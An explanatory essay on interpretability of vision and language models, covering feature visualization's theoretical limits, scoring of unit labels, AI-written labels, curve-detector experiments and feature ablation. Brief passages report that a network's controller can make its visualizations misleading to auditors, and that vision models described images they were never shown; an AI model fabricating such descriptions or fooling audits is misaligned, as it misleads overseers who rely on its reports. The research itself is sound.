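Imagine a series of images that changes gradually from the one that activates a unit least (x = 0) to the one that activates it most (x = 1). The drawing shows the activations of two possible units, A and B, with a star where they coincide:

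```
1.0 |                     B   B   B   B   B   *
0.8 |                 B                   A
0.6 |             B                   A
0.4 |         B                   A
0.2 |     B                   A
0.0 | *   A   A   A   A   A
    +-------------------------------------------
      0   .1  .2  .3  .4  .5  .6  .7  .8  .9  1
```

Unit A stays at 0 until the halfway point and then rises to 1. Unit B rises to 1 by the halfway point and stays there. Both have their minimum at x = 0 and their maximum at x = 1, so a researcher who sees only those two images can't tell the units apart. But the halfway image leaves A inactive and excites B fully. (A is also 0 at other points, and B is also 1 at other points. Tilting the flat parts very slightly would make each extreme unique and hardly change the gap.)

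To state this formally, write f(x) for the unit's activation and

`Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)`

for the least and most activating images and their activations. Let D be any rule for turning this information into a predicted activation for every image. D could be a formula or a person's judgement. A rule that always predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max is never wrong by more than half the range. Theorem 1 rules out any guarantee of doing better. For every rule D and every function f, there is a function f′ of the same kind, with Φ(f′) = Φ(f), for which

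`max over x of | f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x) | ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2`

For example, the rule is given the same information about units A and B, so it makes the same prediction for both. Their activations at the halfway point differ by 1, so the prediction must be wrong by at least 0.5 for at least one of them.

Theorem 2 shows that even an easier question, whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, has no guaranteed answer. At the halfway point, A is at its minimum and B at its maximum, so whichever answer the rule gives is wrong for one of them.

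Both theorems hold for functions in general, neural networks (including those trained to minimize their average error), functions made of straight pieces, and functions that never change direction. Theorem 2 also covers convex functions, which curve upwards like a bowl. For these, the guaranteed error in predicting the activation itself is smaller: a quarter of the range.

The exceptions are narrow:

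- **A constant function** has the same value everywhere, so its extremes reveal everything.
- **A straight line with one input** is fixed by any two of its points. With two inputs, the extremes sometimes determine a linear function, but not always. The functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ can both have their minimum at (0, 1) and their maximum at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0.
- **A function with a known, low limit on its steepness** has little room to vary. A and B both have stretches with a slope of 2. If we knew that the slope never exceeds 1, only the straight line from 0 to 1 would fit.

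Of these, the limit on steepness is the most relevant to real networks. Geirhos and colleagues note that a lower limit goes with greater resistance to small, deliberate changes in the image, which is the aim of adversarial training. This may be one reason adversarially trained networks give clearer visualizations. But the theorems still apply unless the steepest slope is less than twice the average slope between the two extreme images, which is a demanding condition for a classifier.

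### What a worst-case result leaves open

The theorems show that any given rule would fail for some possible unit, but they don't show that training often produces such units. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. How often networks learn them is an open question, and answering it would require a much better theory of what training produces.

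The theorems also concern the largest error over all possible inputs, so one badly predicted image is enough to make that error large. That image might be a pattern no camera would record. But this offers little reassurance about photographs, because if we know nothing else about the unit, its activations for them are as unconstrained as for any other input.

In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, people shown constructed images chose the right photograph 82% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues explain that this is consistent with Theorem 2, because people's way of reading the images can be right for some units but wrong for other possible units with the same images. Nobody can tell from the images alone which kind of unit they have. But the experiment used real channels of GoogLeNet, so it is evidence that people's readings are often right for units that training produces, at least when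 the photographs come from opposite extremes.

Geirhos and colleagues say that their proofs also apply to top natural examples, since knowing the nine photographs that most activate a unit doesn't determine how it responds to other images. Yet people did even better with those photographs than with feature visualizations, so the lack of a guarantee is little help in judging which method is more useful in practice.

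The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of GoogLeNet, using the human accuracy scores from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They started activation maximization from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. Units whose gradients turned less in the first steps were easier for people to predict (rank correlation −.36), but later steps added little. A second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, showed no relation to human accuracy (.02). The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

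### Exploring and confirming

Whoever controls a network can make its feature visualizations misleading while barely changing how it behaves on photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues advise outside auditors not to rely on these visualizations. For networks that nobody has tampered with, they recommend using feature visualization to explore but not to confirm. They also recommend that researchers run the similarity check on any new method they propose, and that anyone using the images combine them with other evidence, such as natural examples.

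Researchers can use the images in an exploratory way, to get ideas about what a unit might respond to, or in a confirmatory way, as evidence that an idea is right. In exploratory use, a wrong idea wastes some time, but a later test can expose it. If the image for the hypothetical channel 212 suggests "dog's face", a researcher can reasonably go on to test that label, but a second image from the same method would not independently confirm it.

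In 2017, Olah and colleagues made a more ambitious claim, that optimization can show "what a model is really looking for" because it separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely accompany them. This is right in the sense that the program's changes to the image do cause the activation to rise, but something that can excite a unit isn't necessarily what excites it in photographs.

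"Feature Visualization" acknowledges part of this problem. It describes the noise that appears without an image prior as a kind of cheating, which activates neurons in ways "that don't occur in real life". Priors were meant to bring the images closer to real use, but the similarity check suggests that legible images can still activate a unit in ways that photographs don't.

The two papers differ less in their practical advice than in their conclusions. Olah and colleagues said that feature visualization would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself, and they checked their reading of the dog-fur channel against photographs. The papers disagree about how much the image adds once photographs have also been examined. Olah and colleagues think it helps to identify the cause, while Geirhos and colleagues think it only suggests a possible one.

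## Does the label hold for images that were not picked to fit it?

To confirm a label, researchers have to check it against photographs that were not chosen for their high activation. A feature visualization and a unit's top natural examples both show only what activates the unit most strongly. Nine photographs from ImageNet's 1.3 million are fewer than one in 100,000. Suppose the hypothetical channel 212 has an activation of 10 for close-ups of dogs' faces and 7 for foxes, doormats and teddy bears. Its top nine photographs could all show dogs, even though most of the photographs that activate it strongly don't.

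### Precision, recall and false alarms

A test of a label sorts photographs in two ways: by whether they fit the label, and by whether they activate the unit above some threshold. Here are invented results for channel 212 and the label "dog's face":

| | Fits the label | Doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Activates the channel | 40 | 160 |
| Doesn't activate it | 60 | 9,740 |

Precision is the share of activating photographs that fit the label, here 40 of 200, or 20%. Recall is the share of fitting photographs that activate the unit, 40 of 100, or 40%. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-fitting photographs that activate the unit, 160 of 9,900, or 1.6%. Precision is poor despite the low false-alarm rate because dogs' faces are rare in the collection. Similarly, when a condition is rare, most patients who show a good clinical sign of it can turn out not to have it. A higher threshold usually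 raises precision and lowers recall.

Testing a label requires held-out photographs, which played no part in choosing the label. It also requires near misses, which resemble photographs that fit the label but lack the supposed feature. For "dog's face", these might be foxes, dogs seen from behind and brown rugs. A random sample may contain very few near misses, so a channel that responds to fur could be mistaken for one that responds to dogs' faces.

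### The butterfly unit

Gale and colleagues also studied how AlexNet's units respond to ordinary photographs. One unit in the first fully connected layer, fc6.1199, looks like a detector of monarch butterflies. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most, 59 show monarchs, a precision of 98%. In 2015, Bolei Zhou and others had proposed calling a unit an object detector if its precision was above 75%.

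The unit also does well on a common measure of selectivity,

`(μ_class − μ_rest) / (μ_class + μ_rest)`

where μ_class is the average activation for monarchs and μ_rest the average for everything else. It scores .92, so monarchs activate it about 24 times as strongly as other photographs do on average.

The researchers ran AlexNet on all 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classifies correctly, 1,241 of which show monarch butterflies. Monarchs appear in 59 of the 60 photographs that activate the unit most, but those 59 are under 5% of the monarch photographs. Another 72 don't activate the unit at all, and the activations for the rest are spread over its whole range.

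A lower threshold catches more monarchs but lets in other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness,

`informedness = recall − false-alarm rate`

which was .82. They report that over 99% of the photographs above this threshold are not monarchs. Their other figures imply slightly less. With 72 monarchs at zero, recall can't exceed .94, so the false-alarm rate can't exceed about .12. That would be some 88,000 other photographs alongside 1,169 monarchs, or 98.7%. The difference hardly matters.

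Either figure makes the unit look worse than it is, because only 0.17% of the photographs show monarchs. With equal numbers of monarchs and other photographs, precision at the same threshold would be at least 88%. So the unit carries a lot of information about monarchs, but no threshold makes it a monarch detector. A strict threshold misses 95% of monarchs, and the threshold that best separates the class lets through far more photographs of other things than of monarchs.

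Gale and colleagues think the unit responds to an unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other classes. An orange and black pattern is an obvious candidate, though they didn't test it. Some of the false alarms may also be photographs that contain monarchs but have a different ImageNet label, but that could hardly explain most of them.

The other units they examined were no better. For each unit, they measured what share of a class's photographs activated it more than any photograph from outside the class did. The highest share was 8%, for another unit that responds to monarchs.

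### Scoring a label by overlap

Precision or recall alone can hide a serious problem, so some researchers use a score that falls when either is low. One example is Network Dissection's overlap score, the area that a channel's activation and a concept share divided by the area that either covers. In terms of precision and recall,

`overlap = 1 / (1/precision + 1/recall − 1)`

We can apply the same formula to whole photographs. For the butterfly unit, 59 of the top 60 photographs show butterflies, and 1,242 photographs are either in the top 60 or show a butterfly, so the overlap is only 0.048. The overlap is low because recall is low, even though precision is 98%.

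But Network Dissection accepts any overlap above 0.04, so it would still label the unit a monarch detector on this result. If a channel's active area and the concept's area are the same size, only about 8% of each has to overlap. Some leniency is reasonable because a blurry activation map can't follow an object's outline exactly, but a threshold this low also admits channels that are active mostly outside the concept's area.

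Gale and colleagues looked at the units with the highest overlap scores for "bus" in three networks. None reached 75% precision in its top 60 ImageNet photographs, and for at least one unit, none of the 60 showed a bus. Two of the networks had learned to classify scenes, so ImageNet may be an unfair test of them.

### Which scores can detect a wrong label?

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 ways of scoring a label. They begin with a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

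| Label | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision is perfect for "animal", which is too broad, and recall is perfect for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only overlap singles out "pet". Researchers who ask people whether a label fits a unit's top photographs measure only precision, so they can't tell whether the label is too broad. (The paper swaps the names "precision" and "recall" because it treats the label as a prediction of the activation.)

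The paper tests this in two ways, both starting from the list of images that fit a unit's correct label. In the missing labels test, the researchers delete each image from the list with probability one half. In the extra labels test, they add random images until the list is about twice as long. Either change makes the list worse, so a good score should fall. To pass, a score had to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. The researchers applied this standard to real units from image and language models and to simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

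The table shows how often some of the scores fell for real units:

| Score | Half the list missing | False images added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% | 0% | Fails |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fails |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | Fails |
| Difference in average activation | 60% | 99% | Fails |
| Overlap | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | Passes |
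| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Passes |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Passes |
| Correlation, half the images from the top | 88% | 60% | Fails |

AUC is the chance that a random activating image fits the label better than a random inactive one, with ties counting half. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it always ranks labels in the same order as overlap.

Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 images fit a label and exactly those 10 activate the unit. Wrongly marking 10 more images as fitting the label lowers accuracy from 100% to 99.99%, which is too small a drop to count. Precision doesn't change, since every activating image is still marked as fitting. Overlap falls from 1 to 0.5.

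The last row of the table covers a common practice: many studies save money by taking half their test images from the top of the unit's range. Correlation passes with a random sample but fails with this kind of sample, which brings correlation closer to measuring precision alone.

Oikarinen and colleagues also used units whose meaning is known, such as output units, and measured how well each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. Correlation did best, averaging .88 out of 1, compared with .81 for overlap and .67 for precision.

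A good score must pass both tests, but passing them is not enough, because the tests delete and add images at random, while real labels are usually wrong in a systematic way. Reassuringly, the results were almost identical when the researchers instead added images from a real broader category. But no score can distinguish two labels that fit exactly the same test images, so even a good score needs near misses among the test images.

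### Labels written by AI models

A sparse autoencoder may have hundreds of thousands of features, too many for people to label, so researchers often have AI models write the labels. MILAN, an early method for image networks, trained a small network to describe the natural images that most activate a unit. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to pick the best match from a list of concepts. Describe-and-Dissect uses existing language models to write more detailed descriptions. MAIA is an agent that can also generate and edit images to test hypotheses. These methods rely mostly on photographs rather than feature visualizations.

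Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, tested such labels over the whole range of activations. For 100 random units in each of two networks, paid raters marked which photographs fit each label, and the researchers estimated how strongly a photograph's fit correlated with the unit's activation. They mostly showed raters photographs likely to affect the result, and corrected for this in the calculation. This and a better way of combining the ratings cut the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720.

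The correlations were low, averaging .12 for both Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, .16 for CLIP-Dissect, and .19 for Linear Explanations, a method that chooses the concept that best predicts a unit's activation across all images. A correlation of .12 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in activation. The researchers suggest that labels based on top examples are too specific to describe weaker activations, and that methods based on language models are less consistent from unit to unit.

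The true correlations may be somewhat higher. Raters made mistakes on about 13% of photographs. If one photograph in 1,000 fits a label, they would wrongly mark about 130 of the 1,000, and the researchers could only partly correct for this. The study also allowed each label only one concept, which puts polysemantic units at a disadvantage. It ran MAIA with GPT-4o and Describe-and-Dissect with a small Llama model, both 2024 models.

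Newer models write better labels, at least for features of language models. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write texts to fit each label and checked whether the texts activated the feature. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, labels from GPT-4o-mini scored 21%, those from GPT-5 39%, and those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 40%. One of the weaker labels described a feature as responding to code and web development. A text about HTML buttons fitted this label but didn't activate the feature, whereas a text about the programming language Dart activated it strongly.

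### Testing labels with generated images and near misses

Researchers can test a label for a unit in an image network by giving the label to an image generator and checking whether the generated pictures activate the unit. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, counted how many of these pictures activated the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do. The photographs that most strongly activated one unit had suggested two labels, "Small Round Beards" and "Curly Dense Coat". Only 26% of the pictures generated from the first label passed the threshold, compared with 98% for the second.

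Only 1% of ordinary photographs would pass this threshold, so even 26% is well above chance. Beards may share some of the curly texture that the unit responds to. The second label is clearly better, which the top photographs alone had not shown.

For a layer of ResNet50, labels from Ji and colleagues' method averaged 86%, compared with 45% to 58% for earlier methods. Their method discards labels that score poorly, and without this step it averaged 73%.

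The test also measures only recall. If a unit responds to all dogs, pictures of "black poodles" will activate it every time, although the label is far too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining generated images with a separate measure of precision. The generator must also be able to draw what the label describes. *LINE* (2026), which refines labels over several rounds, acknowledges that this is a problem for medical and satellite images, and that the search may follow only one of the things a polysemantic unit responds to.

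Near misses can improve a label before anyone tests it. A model given only a unit's top photographs may describe whatever is most prominent in them. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to spiderwebs. Almost all its top photographs contain spiders, so several methods labelled it "spider", although one of the top five shows a web without a spider.

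For each top photograph, Bouanani and colleagues found the most similar photograph that activates the unit less than average. They showed an AI model both sets and asked what appeared only in the top photographs. For 200 sparse autoencoder features, 529 of the model's 600 labels were distinct, compared with 390 when it saw only the top photographs. With all but one of the models they tried, the new labels also predicted activation on other photographs significantly better. The largest improvement was about 18%.

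Another AI model, SigLIP, scored how well those photographs fit the labels, so the measure could also reflect SigLIP's errors. However, in the crowd study described above, Linear Explanations ranked first both on a SigLIP-based score and in human ratings.

Giving near misses too much weight can make a good label worse. Bouanani and colleagues also developed a formula that subtracts what the two sets have in common before selecting a label. For one feature that responds to elephants, the near misses were other animals from the same surroundings. The formula subtracted so much of "animal" that the resulting label was "elephant tree", a kind of plant. When the researchers halved the subtraction, the label became "African elephant".

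### When an AI model scores the labels

AI models often score labels as well as write them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes three common methods for text features. In simulation, a model reads the label and predicts how active the feature is at each word. In detection, it predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it receives passages with some words marked and checks whether the marked words fit the label.

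A high score doesn't necessarily mean the label is good. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 features of the language model GPT-2. The software had marked an average of 3.6 words or word pieces in passages that didn't activate the feature and 1.9 in passages that did. A rule based only on the number of marks was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. The AI scorers, which read the labels, were right 83.8% of the time.

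The rule had an advantage because Chen gave it the number of marks in the inactive passages. But a second rule without this information scored 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the AI scorers.

On passages without these clues, a different scorer's predictions correlated .33 with the actual activations when the scorer had the right label, and .01 when it had another feature's label. So the labels did contain information, but the original scores were a poor measure of how much. Chen didn't show that the labels were bad or that published rankings of features were wrong.

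### The labelling model's own expectations

An AI model can also describe things that aren't there. *MIRAGE* (2026) asked vision models questions about images without supplying the images. The models described images anyway. Their descriptions fitted their answers and looked no different from those they gave for real images. The paper attributes the descriptions to the models' knowledge, biases and guesses from the context. Just naming the dataset a question came from made the models' answers considerably more accurate.

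The Chapmans suspected something similar of clinicians, who seemed to fill in from their own expectations what the patients' drawings did not show. The experiment tested general vision models, not models that were labelling units, and a missing image is an extreme case. Still, it suggests that a fluent, detailed description isn't evidence that the model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) found that this behaviour leaves a recognizable trace in a model's activations, so researchers may eventually be able to use them to detect it.

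Labelling models also have different biases, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *DECODE* that different models often write contradictory labels for the same feature. Their system treats agreement among three models as a sign that a label is right. But they acknowledge that the models may share a bias, so they also use three different scores and have people inspect selected features.

A more direct check is to test deliberately mismatched labels. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gave text features the labels of other features, and in a second test had a language model write labels from random, unrelated sentences. Both kinds of label predicted activation barely better than chance. Testing a label against activations can therefore show that it doesn't describe the feature, even if it reads well.

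No one appears to have published a test of this kind for feature visualizations. Researchers could run the null comparisons described earlier with a labelling model in place of human viewers, and count how often the model confidently names an object. They should allow "nothing recognizable" as an answer, and keep file names, class names and anything else that hints at the expected label out of its input.

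A different model should then score the labels on new images. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this for text. Two language models each write labels and test the other's on separate articles. The test includes near misses, which are passages where a similar feature is active but the labelled one isn't. This keeps a model from scoring its own labels, but it can't remove associations that both models learned from similar training data. Both could still match a passage about spiders to a feature that responds to webs.

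## Can experiments on the input and the network confirm the feature?

Fur, eyes and noses usually appear together in photographs, so even a well-chosen set of photographs may not show which of them activates a unit. To separate these features, researchers can make test images that each contain only one. They can also change the network and check whether its output changes as it should if the unit's label is correct.

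### Turning a label into predictions

The three readings of the hypothetical channel 212 predict different activations for simple test images:

| Test image | If it responds to brown fur | If it responds to dark spots on brown | If it responds to dogs' faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown fur without spots | High | Low | Low |
| Dark discs scattered on smooth brown | Low | High | Low |
| Face of a white dog | Low | Low | High |

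Researchers should decide what counts as high activation before they run the test. If the scattered discs activate the channel strongly and the white dog doesn't, the label "dog's face" is wrong, even if the visualization looks like a dog's face.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to turn a vague claim into a falsifiable one. They begin with the claim that neurons selective for particular features are the "foundation" of how networks function, which no result could refute because "foundation" is undefined. A slightly better version predicts that such neurons exist, but finding some proves little unless we know how many would occur by chance. A third version predicts that removing these neurons will lower the network's accuracy.

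In the strongest version of a removal experiment, researchers name a feature, such as curves, and predict that removing curve-selective neurons will lower accuracy on round objects, and that removing the most selective ones will do the most damage. They also state a rival explanation, that the network represents curves in directions spread across many neurons. If that is right, removing such a direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

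### Testing curve detectors with photographs

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) also studied curves, and did so unusually thoroughly, examining ten channels in an early layer of GoogLeNet. The researchers expected the work to take a week, but it took months.

They made four claims. Curves themselves activate these channels, rather than something that accompanies curves. The channels respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. The channels have no important second function. Together, the ten channels cover all curve orientations.

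Activation maximization produced curves every time, even when the optimization rewarded differences between images. But this doesn't show whether a corner would activate the unit as strongly as a curve, or whether something else causes the unit's weaker activations.

One of the researchers therefore sorted more than 800 images by hand for a single channel, without seeing the activations. The images came from the channel's full range of activations. His categories were curves, imperfect curves, curves with a very different orientation, and images without a curve, and they matched different levels of activation well.

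Strong activations are rare, however. The channel is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the images he classed as curves activate it weakly or not at all. The researchers weighted each activation by how often it occurs instead of reporting precision and recall, because labelling errors among the many weak cases would have dominated recall. For example, if 1% of images give an activation of 500 and 10% give 20, the first group contributes 5 to the average and the second contributes 2. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the channel's output.

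The researchers attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the channel by mistake. When an image activated the channel without an obvious curve, they visualized the activity in the previous layer that caused the activation, and saw faint curves. This is weak support, because they were again reading constructed images and expected to find curves. The man who sorted the images had also started to see afterimages and could no longer tell subtle curves from illusions.

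### Drawing curves and corners

When a program draws the test images, it sets the shape, so nobody has to judge whether an image contains a curve. Cammarata and colleagues drew curves with many combinations of orientation and radius and recorded how strongly each one activated the channel. The curves that activated it most reached up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs, and they resembled the curve in its visualization. Many of the photographs that activated the channel most showed clocks, but the drawings contained none, so the channel can be activated without a clock.

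The researchers then tried corners, which share some of a curve's orientations. A corner activated the channel most when it came closest to the preferred curve, and less when only one of its sides lined up with part of that curve. The activation rose with each step as the program rounded the corners. If sharp corners had activated the channel as strongly as curves, the label would have been wrong.

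The label "curve detector" is still a simplification. Straight edges at certain orientations activate the channel a little, and barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't draw every possible shape.

One test of whether the ten curve channels form a family was to rotate photographs that activated one of them. As that channel's activation fell, the activation of the channel for the next orientation rose. The ten channels leave some gaps between orientations, and other channels that respond to two curves at once help fill them.

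### Reading the weights and rebuilding the detector

The weights are a different kind of evidence. Activity in an earlier channel raises the detector's activation if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked at the weights that connect simpler curve channels to the ten curve detectors. When a simpler channel has a similar orientation to the detector, the positive weights lie along a curve, so the detector adds up evidence for short pieces of curve in the right places. Channels for the opposite orientation have negative weights there. The researchers found no sign of a second function, but they didn't understand the role of many small weights.

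This evidence isn't fully independent of feature visualization. As Rohin Shah explains in the Alignment Newsletter, the researchers "name" each channel by its visualization before they interpret the weights between channels. If they misread an earlier channel, they will also misread the weights that lead from it.

Finally, they tried to build curve detectors themselves. Shah reports that one of them set the weights of a system with about 50,000 parameters by hand, without looking at the original network. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues compared the hand-built detectors with the learned ones on drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations. The hand-built version did worse on colours and textures.

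The hand-built detectors show that the proposed method can detect curves. Detectors based on a wrong or incomplete account might have failed. They don't prove that GoogLeNet uses exactly the same method, since different calculations can produce similar responses to simple drawings. A harder test would be to put the hand-built detectors into GoogLeNet and measure how much its classifications change.

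The experiments depend on people's readings of images to different degrees:

| Evidence | Does someone have to interpret an image? |
|---|---|
| Constructed images | Yes |
| Photographs sorted by hand | Yes, but without seeing the activations |
| Rotated photographs | No, a program measures the activations |
| Drawn curves and corners | No, a program sets the shapes |
| Weights | Partly, because labels for earlier channels come from images |
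| Hand-built detectors | Not to compare their activations with the originals |

Curve detectors are relatively easy to test because a program can draw curves from a few numbers. For a channel that seems to detect dogs' heads, Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a three-dimensional model of a dog's head from different angles. But someone still has to think of what else might activate the channel, such as a head-shaped object covered in fur.

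### Showing optimized images to living neurons

Neuroscientists have tested optimized images on real neurons. They can't calculate how each pixel affects a living neuron's firing, so they use one of two methods.

One test is to train a network to predict neurons' responses, optimize an image on that network, and then show the image to the animal. In 2019, Walker and colleagues did this for the visual cortex of mice and found that the optimized images excited neurons more than control images did. Bashivan and colleagues used a network model to make images for monkeys, and these drove activity in visual area V4 beyond the levels that natural images produced. Such experiments test the model as well as the image, because a poor model would produce images that don't excite the neurons.

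The second method works without a model of the neuron. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, showed monkeys pictures from an image generator and recorded how strongly a neuron fired. A genetic algorithm then used the pictures that drew the strongest responses to produce new ones, and the cycle repeated. This study and Bashivan's appeared on the same day, and Williams reported both in *Machine Learning Optimizes Images for Stimulating Monkey Neurons*. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, evaluated the second method on units of artificial networks, which allow far more tests than an animal does.

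Ponce and colleagues found that the evolved images excited neurons more than large numbers of natural images did, and that a new image's similarity to the evolved ones predicted the neuron's response to it. The second result is stronger evidence than a high response to one image, because it extends to images that the search did not produce. But neither result tests whether a person's name for the picture is accurate.

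In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) ran two image searches at once for the same recording site in a monkey's visual cortex. A site picks up signals from one neuron or a small group. One search used a generator that makes textures, and the other used one that makes realistic objects. For one site, the texture search ended with a brown curved surface, and the object search ended with a bird-like creature on grass.

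The two pictures produced similar firing rates, with no significant difference (p = .33). Someone who saw only the second picture might have called the site a bird detector, and its strong response would have seemed to confirm the label. The researchers think the site responded to a curved edge that both pictures shared, like the one along the bird's neck.

Their evidence for such shared details across sites is statistically clear but weak. They mapped which parts of each picture best predicted the firing. The maps for the two pictures from the same site had a median correlation of only .13, compared with about 0 for pictures from different sites. A site that records several neurons might also respond to two unrelated things. A more direct test would be to show the edge without the bird, and the bird with a differently shaped neck.

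The generator also limits what a search can find. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, the texture search raised firing significantly at all ten sites and the object search at none. In a later area, the two succeeded about equally often, at 67 and 65 of 106 sites. A failed search may therefore mean that the generator can't produce what the neuron responds to.

### Removing or amplifying a feature

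A unit can respond to churches even if the network doesn't use it to recognize them. To test whether the network uses the unit, researchers can weaken it and see whether the network stops recognizing churches.

*SALVE* did this with sparse autoencoder features near the output of a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. It identified the feature most associated with each class, then changed the weights between the network's activations and its class scores:

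`w′ = w · max(0, 1 − α·|c|)`

Here w is the weight on one activation, c is how strongly the feature contributes to that activation, and α is the strength of the edit. With α = 2, the edit removes the weight when c = 0.5 and reduces it by 20% when c = 0.1. Changing the minus sign to a plus amplifies the feature.

Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on other classes. For one photograph containing both a church and a golf ball, suppressing this feature changed the network's prediction from "church" to "golf ball", as did amplifying the "golf ball" feature.

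So the network depends on the activations that this feature contributes to, but the feature may not represent churches. The paper chose it because it was most strongly associated with church photographs, and a feature for stone walls might have passed the same test. Two other methods also reduced accuracy on the class to nearly zero, and one of them used only the activations for a single example photograph, without the autoencoder. The result therefore can't show that the autoencoder found the network's own feature.

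*SALVE* can also predict how strong an edit has to be. For one photograph, the strength that cancels the evidence for a class is approximately

`α ≈ Σ wⱼxⱼ / Σ |cⱼ|wⱼxⱼ`

where xⱼ are the activations. If the evidence adds up to 8 and the lower sum is 2, the estimate is 4. These estimates were close to the exact values for the ResNet-18, but much too low for a vision transformer. This is a numerical prediction that can fail, but it would be just as accurate if someone had given the feature the wrong name.

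Another feature is a better test of a label. *SALVE* called it a "tower" feature because the photographs that activated it most strongly showed churches and petrol pumps with tower-like shapes. Removing the feature lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, even though both classes appeared in those photographs. The paper's explanation is that the network can also recognize churches by steeples and stained glass, while it relies on the tower feature to recognize some older, column-shaped pumps.

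That explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. To test it, researchers could sort the pumps by shape before the edit and predict that recognition will worsen most for the tall ones. They could also suppress the tower feature together with the features for steeples and stained glass. If the network has several ways to recognize a church, this should impair its recognition of churches much more than suppressing the tower feature alone.

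Suppressing the tower feature also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. *SALVE* suggests that the network had learned to treat towers as evidence against chain saws. But the improvement might have nothing to do with towers, because the edit changes every class's weights on the affected activations, and other features also contribute to those activations.

### When other parts of the network compensate

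Removing a feature may change nothing even if the network uses it. Suppose that a class score is the larger of two activations, a and b:

`score = max(a, b)`

If both are 5, removing either one leaves the score at 5, so a researcher who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing both together reveals the mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, in which several mechanisms are each enough to produce the same behaviour.

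Leavitt and Morcos describe real cases that may have this explanation. Researchers had found a neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, but removing it barely affected the model's ability to tell the difference. In other experiments, removing single neurons that strongly preferred certain classes did no more harm than removing other neurons. Removing several together, however, suggested that such selectivity was mildly useful.

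A drop in performance after removing a neuron can mislead too. The rest of the network learned to work with that neuron present, so the drop doesn't show whether a network trained without it would perform worse. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. These networks performed about as well as networks trained without the penalty, and sometimes better.

This is good evidence that networks don't need neurons devoted to particular classes, but not that they can do without curve detectors, which may have little class selectivity because curves occur in many classes.

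### What causal tests still lack

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, think causal methods come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than visualizations do. But they identify three common problems, mainly from work on language models. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours, so the feature's role remains unclear. The same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Several features may also seem to control the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the real cause.

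One of their examples is an imaginary translation model whose training texts mention only male doctors, and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words might represent "doctor" or "male". Changing the neuron would have the same effect in either case. Researchers can tell the two apart only by testing the model on new sentences, such as ones about female doctors or men with other jobs.

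Lee and colleagues say that a falsifiable claim about a cause needs a stable unit, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success and failure. *SALVE* partly meets these requirements. It trained autoencoders from ten different starting points and found that suppressing a class's main feature had a consistent effect, although the features themselves could vary. The effect is reproducible, but it doesn't show which of those features, if any, the network uses. To find out, researchers would need photographs for which the candidate features predict different results.
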